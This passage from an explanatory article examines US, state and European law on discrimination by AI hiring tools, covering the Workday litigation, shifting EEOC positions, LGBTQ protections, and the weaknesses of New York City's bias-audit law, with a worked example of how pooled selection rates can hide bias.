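In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley, which Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says took a "novel position" on vendors' liability. The EEOC has since deleted the AI guidance cited in the brief. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact, the American form of indirect discrimination, to enforce civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, issuing an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact rules are unconstitutional. The opinion focuses on race, according to Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026).

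Supporters of the change argue that liability for unequal results pushes employers towards quotas. Private claimants can still sue, because the opinion doesn't bind the courts and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, in 1991. But they have lost the help of an agency with investigators and the power to demand records, which claimants challenging a secret model need more than most.

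States and cities have gone in different directions.

| | In force | Main rule on automated hiring |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Since July 2023 | A yearly independent bias audit with published results, and notice to applicants |
| California | Since October 2025 | Discrimination law expressly covers automated tools, and employers must keep records for four years |
| Illinois | Since January 2026 | A ban on AI that has a discriminatory effect, and notice to applicants |
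| Texas | Since January 2026 | A ban on intentional discrimination only |
| Colorado | From January 2027 | Notice, explanation and human review |

Colorado's law replaces a much broader one from 2024, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI. Legislators postponed the 2024 law, then repealed it before it took effect. In December 2025 Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he criticised Colorado's by name in the order.

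### Where queer people have protection

The laws on hiring software mostly borrow their list of protected groups from general discrimination law, and those lists differ.

| | Sexual orientation | Transgender people | Non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal job law | Yes | Yes, in hiring and firing | No Supreme Court ruling |
| European Union directives | Only in employment | Partly, through the rules on sex | Not mentioned |
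| Great Britain | Yes | Yes, as "gender reassignment" | Unclear. One tribunal said yes in 2020 |
| Australia, federal law | Yes | Yes, as *Tickle v Giggle* confirmed | Yes, under a broad definition of gender identity |

Many American states and EU countries go further. If a bank's model turns down a gay man for a loan, he has no claim under the EU directives but usually has one under national law. But more than 60 countries criminalise same-sex relations, and someone there who complained about a biased model could face prosecution.

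In the United States, protection rests on *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the 2020 Supreme Court ruling that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. ReligiousLiberty.TV's *Federal Judge Rules in Favor of Texas and Heritage Foundation* notes that the ruling left open the use of bathrooms and pronouns at work. EEOC guidance from 2024 treated repeated, intentional misgendering as harassment, but in 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas struck down the parts on bathrooms, dress and pronouns.

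The EEOC has since changed its position. In February 2026 it decided that federal agencies may keep single-sex bathrooms, though it acknowledged that it had no authoritative precedent to follow (EEOC, 2026). A month later it upheld limits on transition care in federal employees' health insurance, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026).

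Neither decision concerns hiring. An employer whose model marked applicants down for belonging to an LGBTQ student society could still be breaking federal law. But a transgender employee whose company's chatbot keeps misgendering her has a weaker case than she would have had in 2024.

Proving indirect discrimination is even harder for queer applicants, because few employers have the records needed to calculate their selection rate. In Europe, data protection law partly makes up for this. The Court of Justice ruled in January 2025 that a French rail company did not need to make customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" to sell them a ticket. In March it ruled that a public authority must correct a wrong gender entry and may not demand proof of surgery first.

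### Are audits worth the trouble?

Companies that sell or use these tools argue that discrimination is already illegal, whoever or whatever makes the decision, so separate duties for software add cost without adding protection. Large vendors can absorb that cost more easily than small ones. Their strongest argument is that rules that apply only to software favour human judgement, which nobody audits. If a model treats women better than the managers it replaces, an employer that drops the model to avoid the paperwork makes women worse off.

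One objection to relying on existing law is that it works only for people who can prove their case, and the Workday plaintiffs have spent years trying to get the figures they need to do so. Hiring software can also affect far more applicants than a prejudiced manager could. Employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through Workday's software in the period the case covers, according to court filings cited in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

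New York City shows how little a weak audit law can achieve. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers there and reported in 2024 that only 18 had published an audit and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. The others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human discretion and lets each employer judge whether its own tool qualifies. Employers with bad audit results therefore have a reason to decide that their tools aren't covered.

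Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller found that the responsible city agency had received two complaints in two years. The agency had found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

An employer can also comply fully and still learn little about whether its tool discriminates. The city requires the same ratio of selection rates as in the invented case but sets no minimum, so the audit law allows a tool with a ratio of 0.25 once the employer has published that number. A good overall ratio may also hide bias in particular jobs. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for engineering posts, and as many again for care posts. A tool that favors men for engineering and women for care could still select women and men at the same rate overall.

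| | Women selected | Men selected | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.33 |
| Care | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 2.00 |
| Both | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

An auditor who pooled the two would report perfect equality for a tool that steers women into care work. Sellers describes Stanford research which found that a hiring tool could likewise pass an overall audit and still systematically screen out Black applicants. The AI Act has a different weakness, because it lets most developers of hiring tools certify their own compliance without an outside auditor.

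These failures are a reason to impose different duties, though not necessarily heavier ones. The law could require employers to keep records of selection rates for each job and hand them over when an applicant brings a credible claim. This would probably cost less than a yearly audit, and it would have given the Workday plaintiffs much of the data they are still trying to get.
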